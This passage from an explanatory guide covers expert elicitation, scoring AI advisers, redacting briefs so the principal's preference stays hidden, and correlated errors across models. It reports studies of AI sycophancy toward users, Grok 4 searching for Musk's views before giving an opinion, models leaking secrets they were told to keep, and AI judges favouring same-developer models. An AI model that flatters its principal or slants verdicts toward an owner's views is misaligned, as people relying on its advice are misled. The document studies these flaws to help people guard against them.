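Two other protocols rely more on discussion, but both begin with private estimates. One is IDEA, in which people give private estimates before and after a discussion. Wintle and colleagues used it to predict whether published findings would replicate. For a quantity, the facilitator asks each person for the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and adding a little on each side. The organisers can use seed questions to weight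 the final estimates.

The Australian Department of Defence combined IDEA with Cooke's scoring in an assessment of equipment reliability. The average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Averaging the experts' estimates with equal weights improved calibration, and so did discussion followed by a second estimate. Weighting the experts by performance then made the ranges more informative. In Wintle and colleagues' test, participants were right 84% of the time about whether a finding would replicate, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much the discussion contributed.

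In the Sheffield framework, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, the experts also begin by writing down their own quantiles. The facilitator draws each person's distribution for the group, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Agreement is easier because nobody has to give up a personal opinion. But the result depends on the facilitator's skill and on who argues well, and the framework does not use seed questions to check whether the persuasive members are accurate.

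The protocols suit different problems. Experts who hold different information need to talk to each other. If the main danger is overconfidence, the organisers need to test the experts, because people with the same misplaced confidence can easily agree. IDEA with seed questions combines discussion and testing, but it takes more of everyone's time.

### Scoring an AI's blind answers

A principal can test an AI before she relies on it. Suppose she has records of 20 past projects. She can describe each project as it stood at the start, leave out her own opinion and ask the AI for three quantiles of its duration. If 12 of the 20 true durations fall outside the AI's 90% ranges, she should treat its next range as much too narrow. A colleague who doesn't know the outcomes can answer the same questions, and Cooke's formula then gives one weight for the AI and one for the colleague.

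Past decisions can also supply the rates that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose 20 of the firm's old plans turned out to be sound and 10 did not. If the AI, judging them blind, endorses 16 of the sound plans and 3 of the unsound ones, its approval rates are 80% and 30%, the same as the selective adviser's in the first section. Its approval of a new plan then multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by about 2.7. But ten unsound plans are too few to estimate the second rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which would put the multiplier between 12 and 1.2.

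More questions would narrow this down, and an AI can answer hundreds. Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square approximation behind the calibration score is poor with ten questions and good with 100, a number they call infeasible for human experts. The same miscalibration also scores lower on a longer test, because it is less likely to be due to chance. The precise expert's pattern of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% gets a calibration score of 0.62 on 20 questions but only 0.0005 on 200. To compare an AI with a person, the principal should therefore score both on the same questions.

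Published forecasting results are an imperfect substitute for such a test. Organisers often rank people and AI systems by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A good Brier score does not prove good calibration. In an example from Colson and Cooke, a forecaster says 50% before every toss of a coin. The Brier score is 0.25 whether 50 of 100 tosses are heads, which would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated, or all 100 are, which would make the forecaster very poorly calibrated. A principal should instead check how often the events an AI called 80% likely happened, for example. Even an AI that is well calibrated on elections and share prices may not be well calibrated on the cost of moving a firm's records.

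A more serious problem is that the AI may have seen the answers in training. Human experts can remember published results too, but a language model may have read nearly everything on the subject. Suppose an AI remembers the answers to all 20 seed questions in the worked example and gives very narrow ranges around them, such as 49.5, 50 and 50.5. If the true values fall evenly on either side of its medians, its calibration score is only 0.24, but its information score is 3.8. The product is 0.91, so the AI would outweigh both the cautious and the precise expert. That weight would reflect its memory, which can't help with a question nobody has answered yet.

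The safest seed questions are about events that had not happened when the AI answered. The principal can record its forecasts and score them as the results come in. If she can't wait, she can use private records or events from after the AI's training data ends, with web search switched off. If the AI does much better on older questions than on newer ones of similar difficulty, it is probably remembering some of the answers.

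She should keep the questions and answers private, since a later model may train on anything she publishes. She should also repeat the test when the model, instructions or available tools change, because the old scores are for the previous setup. The test works only for questions that eventually have an answer, so a good record on costs and deadlines is no reason to give weight to the AI's opinion on whether a plan is fair.

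## Keeping the principal's position out of the AI's view

The principal can judge from past cases how good an AI's blind answers are, but only if those answers were blind. She has to keep her preference out of everything the model reads, because experiments suggest that adding "ignore my own preference" to a brief that reveals it is unreliable.

### Telling a model to ignore a view

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on 60 disputes between two people, over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or the washing-up. Each prompt contained a paragraph from each party's point of view, one headed "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story". The model had to answer in one word, "You" or "Them", to show which party it would side with. Varying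 which party was the user and which paragraph came first produced four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts. A model that judged only the content would favour the same party in all four versions.

Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how strongly each leaned toward an answer, which is more informative than the answer alone. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate word a score. The difference between two words' scores, measured in logits, is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and 4.6 means it is about 100 times as likely.

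Changing a party's label from "them" to "me" moved Qwen toward that party by 16.1 logits on average and GPT-4.1 by 9.3. If a dog owner and a neighbour had equally good cases, and GPT-4.1's 9.3-logit shift were split evenly between them, the model would have a 99% chance of siding with the dog owner when the owner asked and a 1% chance when the neighbour asked. Logits magnify differences between near-certain answers, since going from 99% to 99.99% counts as much as going from 50% to 99%. A forced one-word answer is also weak evidence of how balanced a longer reply would be. But both stories stayed the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the gap.

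Christian and Mazor then added an instruction not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if the model didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 logits with each instruction. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's gap to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but the instruction not to be sycophantic made it favour the user's opponent by 5.9 logits. A principal who added that instruction to her brief might get an objection to a good plan, and couldn't tell it from a genuine one.

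*SWAY* (2026) also found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire. As an exception to the pattern, a prompt that made them reason about counterfactuals cut their measured sycophancy to near zero. But errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and the principal can find out whether the prompt worked on her own question only by comparing the answer with a blind one.

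Christian and Mazor's other experiment shows why the average can mislead. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also asked the model each question with race and gender removed, so they could measure how far every other answer was from the truly blind one.

| Average distance from the blind answer, in logits | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
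|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "What would your decision have been if you didn't know?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full version, then a redacted one and a request to forget the first | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without the information more than doubled that distance. In one scholarship case, it favoured male applicants by default but female applicants when asked to answer as if it didn't have the information. Some of the added distance may come from the extra sentences in the prompt, which the blind prompts did not contain, because any rewording can shift a model's answer.

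The last row tests an attempt to start again within a conversation. The model read the full case and then a redacted version, and the user asked it to imagine that it had never seen the full one. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were two to three times as far from the blind ones as the answers given without any instruction. A principal who has already named her favourite supplier therefore can't undo the effect in the same chat.

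### Asking a fresh copy

People can't unlearn what they know, but it is easy to run a model again without the information. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of itself, which had seen none of the conversation, so a label left out of the prompt couldn't influence the copy.

The models used the tool erratically on their own. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself about 35% of the time when asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, and never when told not to discriminate. Its requests left out race and gender, but 18% of them still contained gendered pronouns. In the disputes, the models often gave the copy too little information to answer. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then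 showed the original model its copy's decision.

GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy in 79% of cases, which left much less sycophancy than any of the instructions did. It followed the copy more often when the copy favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). Christian and Mazor take this difference to mean that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that a model gives some weight to its own first opinion, which already leans toward the user, and so accepts a favourable verdict more readily. On either explanation, the principal should read the copy's answer herself, because some of the bias returns when a model that can see her position passes the answer on.

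### Newer models

Both of these models predate 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current ones. The nearest recent test is in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which concerns characters in games. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The language model playing the character receives the sentence and a note of which languages the character knows. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

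Each scene had a twin in which only the hidden object and place were different, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open models, characters revealed speech they couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech marked as out of earshot at a rate 72 points above. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived when asked directly, so the leaks generally weren't due to misunderstanding the restriction.

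The leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition. Compliance also depended on incidental details. When Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the description of the character and other parts of the prompt together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points, although the restriction stayed the same.

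These results are encouraging if the aim is to stop a model from repeating a secret, but a model could keep the principal's preference out of its reply and still let it affect the verdict. Zhang's most reliable remedy was also to withhold the information. When the model received only what its character could perceive, leaks in the open models fell from an average of 61 points to zero, and the characters could still report everything they were allowed to know.

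### How a position leaks

A principal who doesn't state her preference can still reveal it by how she phrases the question. Parikh found that sounding unsure doesn't keep a preference from influencing the model. When users said that one option was the better choice and added "maybe?", models agreed 68% of the time, compared with 48% for the neutral question and 41% when users added "right?". Of the models that agreed less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, most did not agree less often when users said "I'm leaning toward" an option.

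Even a neutral question can favour an answer. Parikh's neutral question named only one option. Approval of that option fell to 31% when the question named both options, and rose to 71% when the question began "Should I go with". A yes-or-no question partly measures how willing the model is to approve of anything. The principal can avoid this by naming all the options and asking for a ranking.

Her choice of documents can also reveal her preference. If she attaches a 40-page proposal from one supplier and single-page quotes from the other two, the AI can guess which one she has been talking to. A file called "Northgate final" is an even stronger hint. Nobody seems to have measured this effect separately. Even an AI that never guessed her preference would be judging from one-sided evidence, because it would know more about the favourite's strengths than about its rivals'.

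Earlier conversation is easier to overlook. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, using some 3,300 messages from invented users. Putting a long conversation with a user before the message raised this rate by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different user. An equally long series of science and coding questions lowered it slightly, so the personal content must matter more than the length.

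A one-paragraph profile of the user had a larger effect. Placed directly before the message, it raised the rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini at the high end. Another person's profile made little difference. The user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

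Many assistants store notes about a user and insert them into later chats. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three such memory systems than when the models were simply given the earlier chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise associates memory profiles with more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles.

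In these experiments the user usually states a claim, and the stored information makes the model more likely to accept it. In a blind consultation, a stored note such as "prefers Northgate, dislikes Alder" could itself reveal the principal's position. Opening a new chat doesn't help if the product carries notes from one chat to the next. The principal has to switch off memory, saved instructions and access to her files and email. She can also send the question through the developer's programming interface, which lets her control what the request contains.

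### When the AI looks the position up

An AI with web search can find a position that nobody gave it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. An Associated Press story, which The Journal ran as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, reported that Grok did this even when the question didn't mention him.

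The independent AI researcher Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. As Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*, he asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. The steps Grok displayed included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and a note that his stance could provide context. It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

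The instructions xAI had given Grok didn't mention Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so when asked for an opinion it searched for his. The question's wording mattered here too. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports tests by the news agency AFP in which Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions.

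On 15 July xAI confirmed much of this explanation, saying that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own and so searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company added an instruction to base responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI was also working on a fix to the model itself. The added instruction keeps Musk's view out only if it stops the search. If Grok still searched and then tried to disregard the results, it would be in the same position as the models that Christian and Mazor told to ignore the user's side.

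Musk owned the company and wasn't the person asking, but an AI can find any principal's views if they are public. A minister's speeches are online, and a firm may have announced its preferred supplier in a press release. The principal can switch search off and supply the documents herself. If the question needs current information, she can have one AI session collect facts about every option, remove anything that refers to her or her firm, and give the result to a new session that can't search. When neither is practical, she should at least read the list of searches the AI ran, since Grok's list showed that it had looked for Musk's posts.

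### Redacting a brief

Suppose the principal with the records to move has drafted this request:

> I'm head of IT and I've more or less settled on Northgate to take over our records. Their demo was excellent, and I've attached their full proposal. Alder is cheaper, but I hear their support is slow. Corvid's quote is in the email below. I'm presenting this to the board on Thursday. Is Northgate the right choice?

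A redacted version could read:

> A firm with 200 employees is choosing a supplier to store its records for the next five years. Two of its last five migrations lost data. The table below gives five facts about each of suppliers K, R and W: the price, the length of the migration, the usual wait for support, the time it took to restore a test file, and the data losses its customers report. Rank the three suppliers. For each one, give the probability that it would finish the move within 12 weeks without losing data. Which fact would most change your ranking if it were wrong?

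She can get from the first version to the second in six steps:

1. Record her own position, with the date and her reasons, in a file that the AI can't reach. She will need it if she decides to reveal her position afterwards.
2. List the facts that a stranger would need to make the decision, and collect each of them for every option.
3. Replace impressions with the facts behind them. "Their demo was excellent" becomes the time that each supplier took to restore a test file.
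4. Remove her title, her audience, her plans and any phrase that ranks the options.
5. Label the options with random letters and put them in random order. Ask again in a second fresh session with the order reversed, since models can favour whatever comes first.
6. Send the brief in a new session without memory, search or access to her files.

Deleting a passage is often worse than replacing it. In Zhang's experiments, deleting a hidden event stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned what they could have observed in only 32% of replies. When Zhang replaced the event with its visible part, such as someone putting something away, the characters mentioned that part every time. If the principal cut the sentence about Alder's support, the AI would lose a fact that may decide the matter.

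With random letters in place of names, the AI can't use what it knows about the real companies. If that knowledge would help, she can keep the names, as long as they don't point to her preference. She should also keep facts that are relevant but revealing, and accept that the answer will be a little less blind. For example, if Corvid already holds the records, staying with it avoids a migration, and the AI needs to know this even though it shows that the firm is thinking of leaving.

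Ideally, somebody else writes the final version, because a colleague who doesn't know which option the principal prefers can't favour it by accident when choosing the facts. An AI can help, but the principal should compare its version with the original. When Zhang asked models to filter scenes for themselves, they often removed information that the character was allowed to have. One reduced a sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" for a character who understood Japanese.

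### Checking the brief for leaks

The principal is badly placed to judge whether her own brief is neutral. She could give it to a second model in a fresh session and ask which supplier the brief's author prefers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this check on requests for advice. The closest published work is *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026).

Researchers gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked it to write a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written by a model keeping a particular word secret. No story contained its secret word, but the second model chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For instance, a model keeping the word "lighthouse" secret wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

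Holtzman and West also told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret. Most models overcompensated, and the guesser then did worse than chance. One model with the secret "patience" wrote about a man hurling a plate against a wall and driving off at ninety. A principal who tries too hard to be fair may likewise give her favourite's weaknesses more space than anyone else's. She should therefore worry if guesses about her favourite are consistently wrong, as well as if they are consistently right.

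Stories leaked a lot, while most models' five-paragraph essays leaked little or nothing. A table with the same facts about each supplier is probably safer than a narrative, because it too leaves the writer fewer choices. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself, so the principal should use a guesser at least as capable as the AI she plans to consult.

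Researchers who run clinical trials sometimes make a similar check by asking patients to guess whether they received the drug or the placebo. If many more guess correctly than expected by chance, the blinding may have failed. But patients may also guess that they took the drug because they got better. The leak check has the same weakness. If Northgate is plainly the best supplier, a second model may guess that the principal prefers it even without a hint in the brief.

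She can remove this ambiguity by testing her redaction procedure on past decisions. For each decision, a colleague writes two drafts from the same facts, one as if the author favoured the first option and the other as if the author favoured the second. Whoever normally redacts the briefs redacts both. The second model is then given the two redacted drafts in random order and must pick the one written to favour the first option. The merits of the options give no clue, because they are the same in both drafts. With 20 decisions, random guessing would give 15 or more correct answers, or 5 or fewer, only about 4% of the time. Asking 20 times about the same pair would be much weaker evidence, because the model would mostly repeat the same answer.

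For a single live decision, the principal can also ask the guesser for its reasons. If it cites price and support times, it is probably judging the suppliers. If it cites a phrase, she can rewrite the phrase and ask again. One correct guess among three suppliers proves little, since a random guess would be right a third of the time.

A leak does harm only if it changes the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a piece of information as influential if removing it, with everything else unchanged, changes the model's answer. It samples four answers without each piece, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The principal can run the same test on a sentence that might reveal their position, or give the adviser both redacted briefs from each pair and compare its rankings.

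Passing the check doesn't prove that a brief is clean. Neither of the outside models that read GPT-5.4's stories could pick the right secret more often than chance. But GPT-5.4 itself picked the wrong one more often than chance would explain, so the secrets had still affected its writing. The guesser may also name her favourite because most heads of IT would prefer it, and redaction can't remove an opinion that the model absorbed in training.

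## Errors that remain shared after the question is blinded

If a principal runs a clean brief ten times through the same model, all ten answers are blind, but a mistake in one run will probably recur in the others. Averaging doesn't cancel such correlated errors, so the ten answers are not equivalent to a panel of ten experts.

### How many independent advisers a panel is worth

Suppose the errors of n advisers all have the same variance, v, and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation, r. The average of their answers then has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent advisers that the panel is worth:

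effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five answers with a correlation r of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Ten are worth about 1.6, and adding more can never bring the total above 1 / r, or about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | 5 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
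| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When the answers come from one model, we can think of each error as the sum of a shared part, which is the same in every run because the model lacks a fact or misreads the question, and a part that varies from run to run. If a single answer has a typical error of 10 and the correlation between errors in different runs is 0.6, the shared part is typically 7.7 and the varying part 6.3. Averaging many runs removes the varying part and leaves an error of 7.7.

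The principal can see only the part of the error that varies between runs. If ten runs all give an estimate of about 12 weeks for moving her records, she has learned only that the model gives that answer consistently. By the diversity prediction theorem, averaging helps only as much as the answers differ, so ten nearly identical answers are hardly better than one.

### Scalable Delphi

One obvious remedy is to have the model play several experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026; not the Lorenz behind the Zurich experiment) builds a complete Delphi panel this way. The model plays five panellists, each with a written persona such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. All five read the same evidence and give an estimate, a plausible range and reasons, then go through the usual Delphi rounds with a language model as facilitator. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median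 of the last round. A three-round human Delphi typically takes three to four months. All the paper's runs with its two main models cost about $530.

To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three published benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked the panel to estimate the hidden rate.

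| Average error, in percentage points | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 panel | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Guessing the average of the other rates | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimated and true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. The estimates became nearly useless when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were drawing on knowledge about the agents. The models don't seem to have memorised the results, because GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus by 13.4 when asked for the Cybench rates without any supporting data.

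These are good results, but the panels answered in a single round, so the tests show that the models are good at this kind of estimate, not that Delphi's feedback improves it. Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with simple rules of thumb rather than with a single plain answer from the same model, so the personas may have added nothing. The panellists' ranges were less reliable than their estimates, containing the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

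Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, this time with two rounds. The first study estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average and Opus's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In the second, on ransomware, the AI panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. For the most capable AI assistance, the human panel's estimate was 30 groups of attackers, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus's was 175.

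The third was Bamber and colleagues' study of the ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels gave a median sea-level contribution of about 65 mm, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. By 2300 the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows the true values in any of the three studies, so the comparisons measure agreement with experts, not accuracy.

The ransomware study also produced a clear example of a shared error, on a question that asked for the average ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Opus panellists instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Neither using different personas nor using a model from a different developer prevented the misreading.

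Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. The one panellist that had read the question as intended first answered $575,000, but after seeing that the panel's mean was $254,000, it decided its answer was an outlier and moved to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist on both models gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. A principal who looked only at the final Opus estimates would have seen more agreement and less sign of the mistake.

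Lorenz and Fritz used the same study to compare the effect of the persona with that of the model.

| Average difference between estimates, in percentage points | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona, and after feedback the personas were almost indistinguishable. The gap between the models persisted partly because each panel saw only its own feedback. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. These figures are gaps between answers, not correlations between errors, so we can't put them into the formula, but they suggest that five personas on one model are much closer to one adviser than to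 five.

### How often different models make the same mistake

If personas add so little, the principal can ask models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on these wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

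*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher overlap on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

Other researchers have measured correlations and used the effective-number formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies to a prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels on products in online shops.

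| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's results, the nine models voting together were right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and making the models' answers more random left the correlation unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

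The answer key in this experiment was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models agreed on a reading that differed from the majority's. But Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on a separate task with more clear-cut answers.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much higher figure for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This number overstates the problem because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the outcome pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human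 forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

The largest studies suggest that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The overlap in mistakes still rose with capability, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

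The more recent models in Hossain and colleagues' study fit this pattern. The three leading models were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The five small models were right only about two thirds of the time, but their mistakes overlapped less.

There is evidence on the other side. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a common-sense test of 12 models, the weaker open-weight models shared the most failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Yet in Kohli's experiment, Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. The model versions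 may have differed, but the contrast suggests that the overlap between two models depends heavily on the task.

Two further studies compare models' answers without counting shared mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models to name one example of a category, such as a colour or a language, and found that newer releases gave slightly more conventional answers. The trend was no longer statistically significant after the researchers separated small models from large ones. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), newer OpenAI and Google models still disagreed considerably on some measurements of the same documents.

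The overlap on multiple-choice and judging tests has probably grown with capability, but nobody should assume a particular figure for a new kind of question. The principal can use her seed questions to measure the overlap if she records which ones each model gets wrong and how, as well as each model's score.

### Other AI panels, and panels that include people

Earlier AI Delphi studies mostly used one model in many roles. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 panellists, who shared 40 expert personas and forecast 100 Metaculus questions. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 points. Barrett and colleagues report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community on these questions, but less decisive.

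They then used the panel to judge possible flaws in an argument that an AI system is safe. For example, it gave a 67% probability that developers have too little incentive to shut a system down. This figure varied by only about 6 points over ten complete runs. Barrett and colleagues considered this consistency an advantage of the method, and it does make the result reproducible. But all 500 panellists were the same model, so their consistency is no evidence that 67% is right.

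Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, also gave GPT-4o-mini a set of personas and asked them open questions about the future of generative AI over five rounds. To check the results, they repeated the study three times and compared the outcomes, which again tests consistency and not accuracy.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with small panels of people. They first asked Gemini the questions from six published expert studies on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, and it matched 95% of the experts' conclusions. They had told it to use only evidence from before each study, but it may have learned the published conclusions in training, and an instruction can't remove them.

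In later tests on athletic training, six senior experts answered along with Gemini. Speed and Metwally found that the AI's answers showed a lack of practical experience. On strength training, Gemini disagreed with the experts on four of 159 items, and all four called for judgment about particular circumstances. If such cases matter to the principal, she will need people who have dealt with them.

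### When the model has learned the principal's view

Redacting the prompt doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A firm might train a model on ten years of its own board papers, or an AI developer might ask its own model whether the developer's safety policy is adequate. Either model could reproduce the principal's position even if the brief contained no hint of it.

Suppose the firm's model, like the selective adviser in the first section, normally approves 80% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. But for plans of a type the firm has always favoured, training makes it repeat the firm's view half the time, so it approves 90% of the sound ones and 65% of the unsound ones. If the principal starts at even odds, an approval of such a plan raises her confidence that it is sound to 58% instead of 73%, however carefully she has redacted the brief.

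A developer's influence shows up in its models' judgments. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and found that they often gave too much credit to models from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Alibaba's large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored against an answer key, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Hiding the models' names wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge that shares a misconception will mark the wrong answer as right whoever wrote it.

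These experiments concern mistakes about facts, and a model could share its developer's mistakes without sharing the developer's opinions on regulation or politics. The Grok 4 episode is more relevant to opinions, because the model used its developer's position to guide its own answer. But Grok had to search for that position, so the episode doesn't show that the position was in its weights. If a model had absorbed the same opinion in training, there would be no searches for the principal to check.

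A model can also agree with the principal because both learned from the same sources. Spiro compared the topics on which models and Metaculus forecasters tended to be too high or too low. For questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, when people could not have been copying it, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. That suggests the models inherited common human biases, but the comparison covers only five topics, so the correlation could be due to chance. If a principal holds the conventional view in her field, a blind AI may well give the same view.

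She can use old decisions to test whether the model learned the firm's views in training. She should choose plans that the firm favoured and that later failed, leaving out any whose outcomes appear in the training documents. If the firm's own model endorses many more of these plans than an outside model of similar ability, it has probably learned the firm's preferences. An AI developer's model should not be the only adviser on a question about that developer's conduct.

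### What reduces the dependence, and by how much

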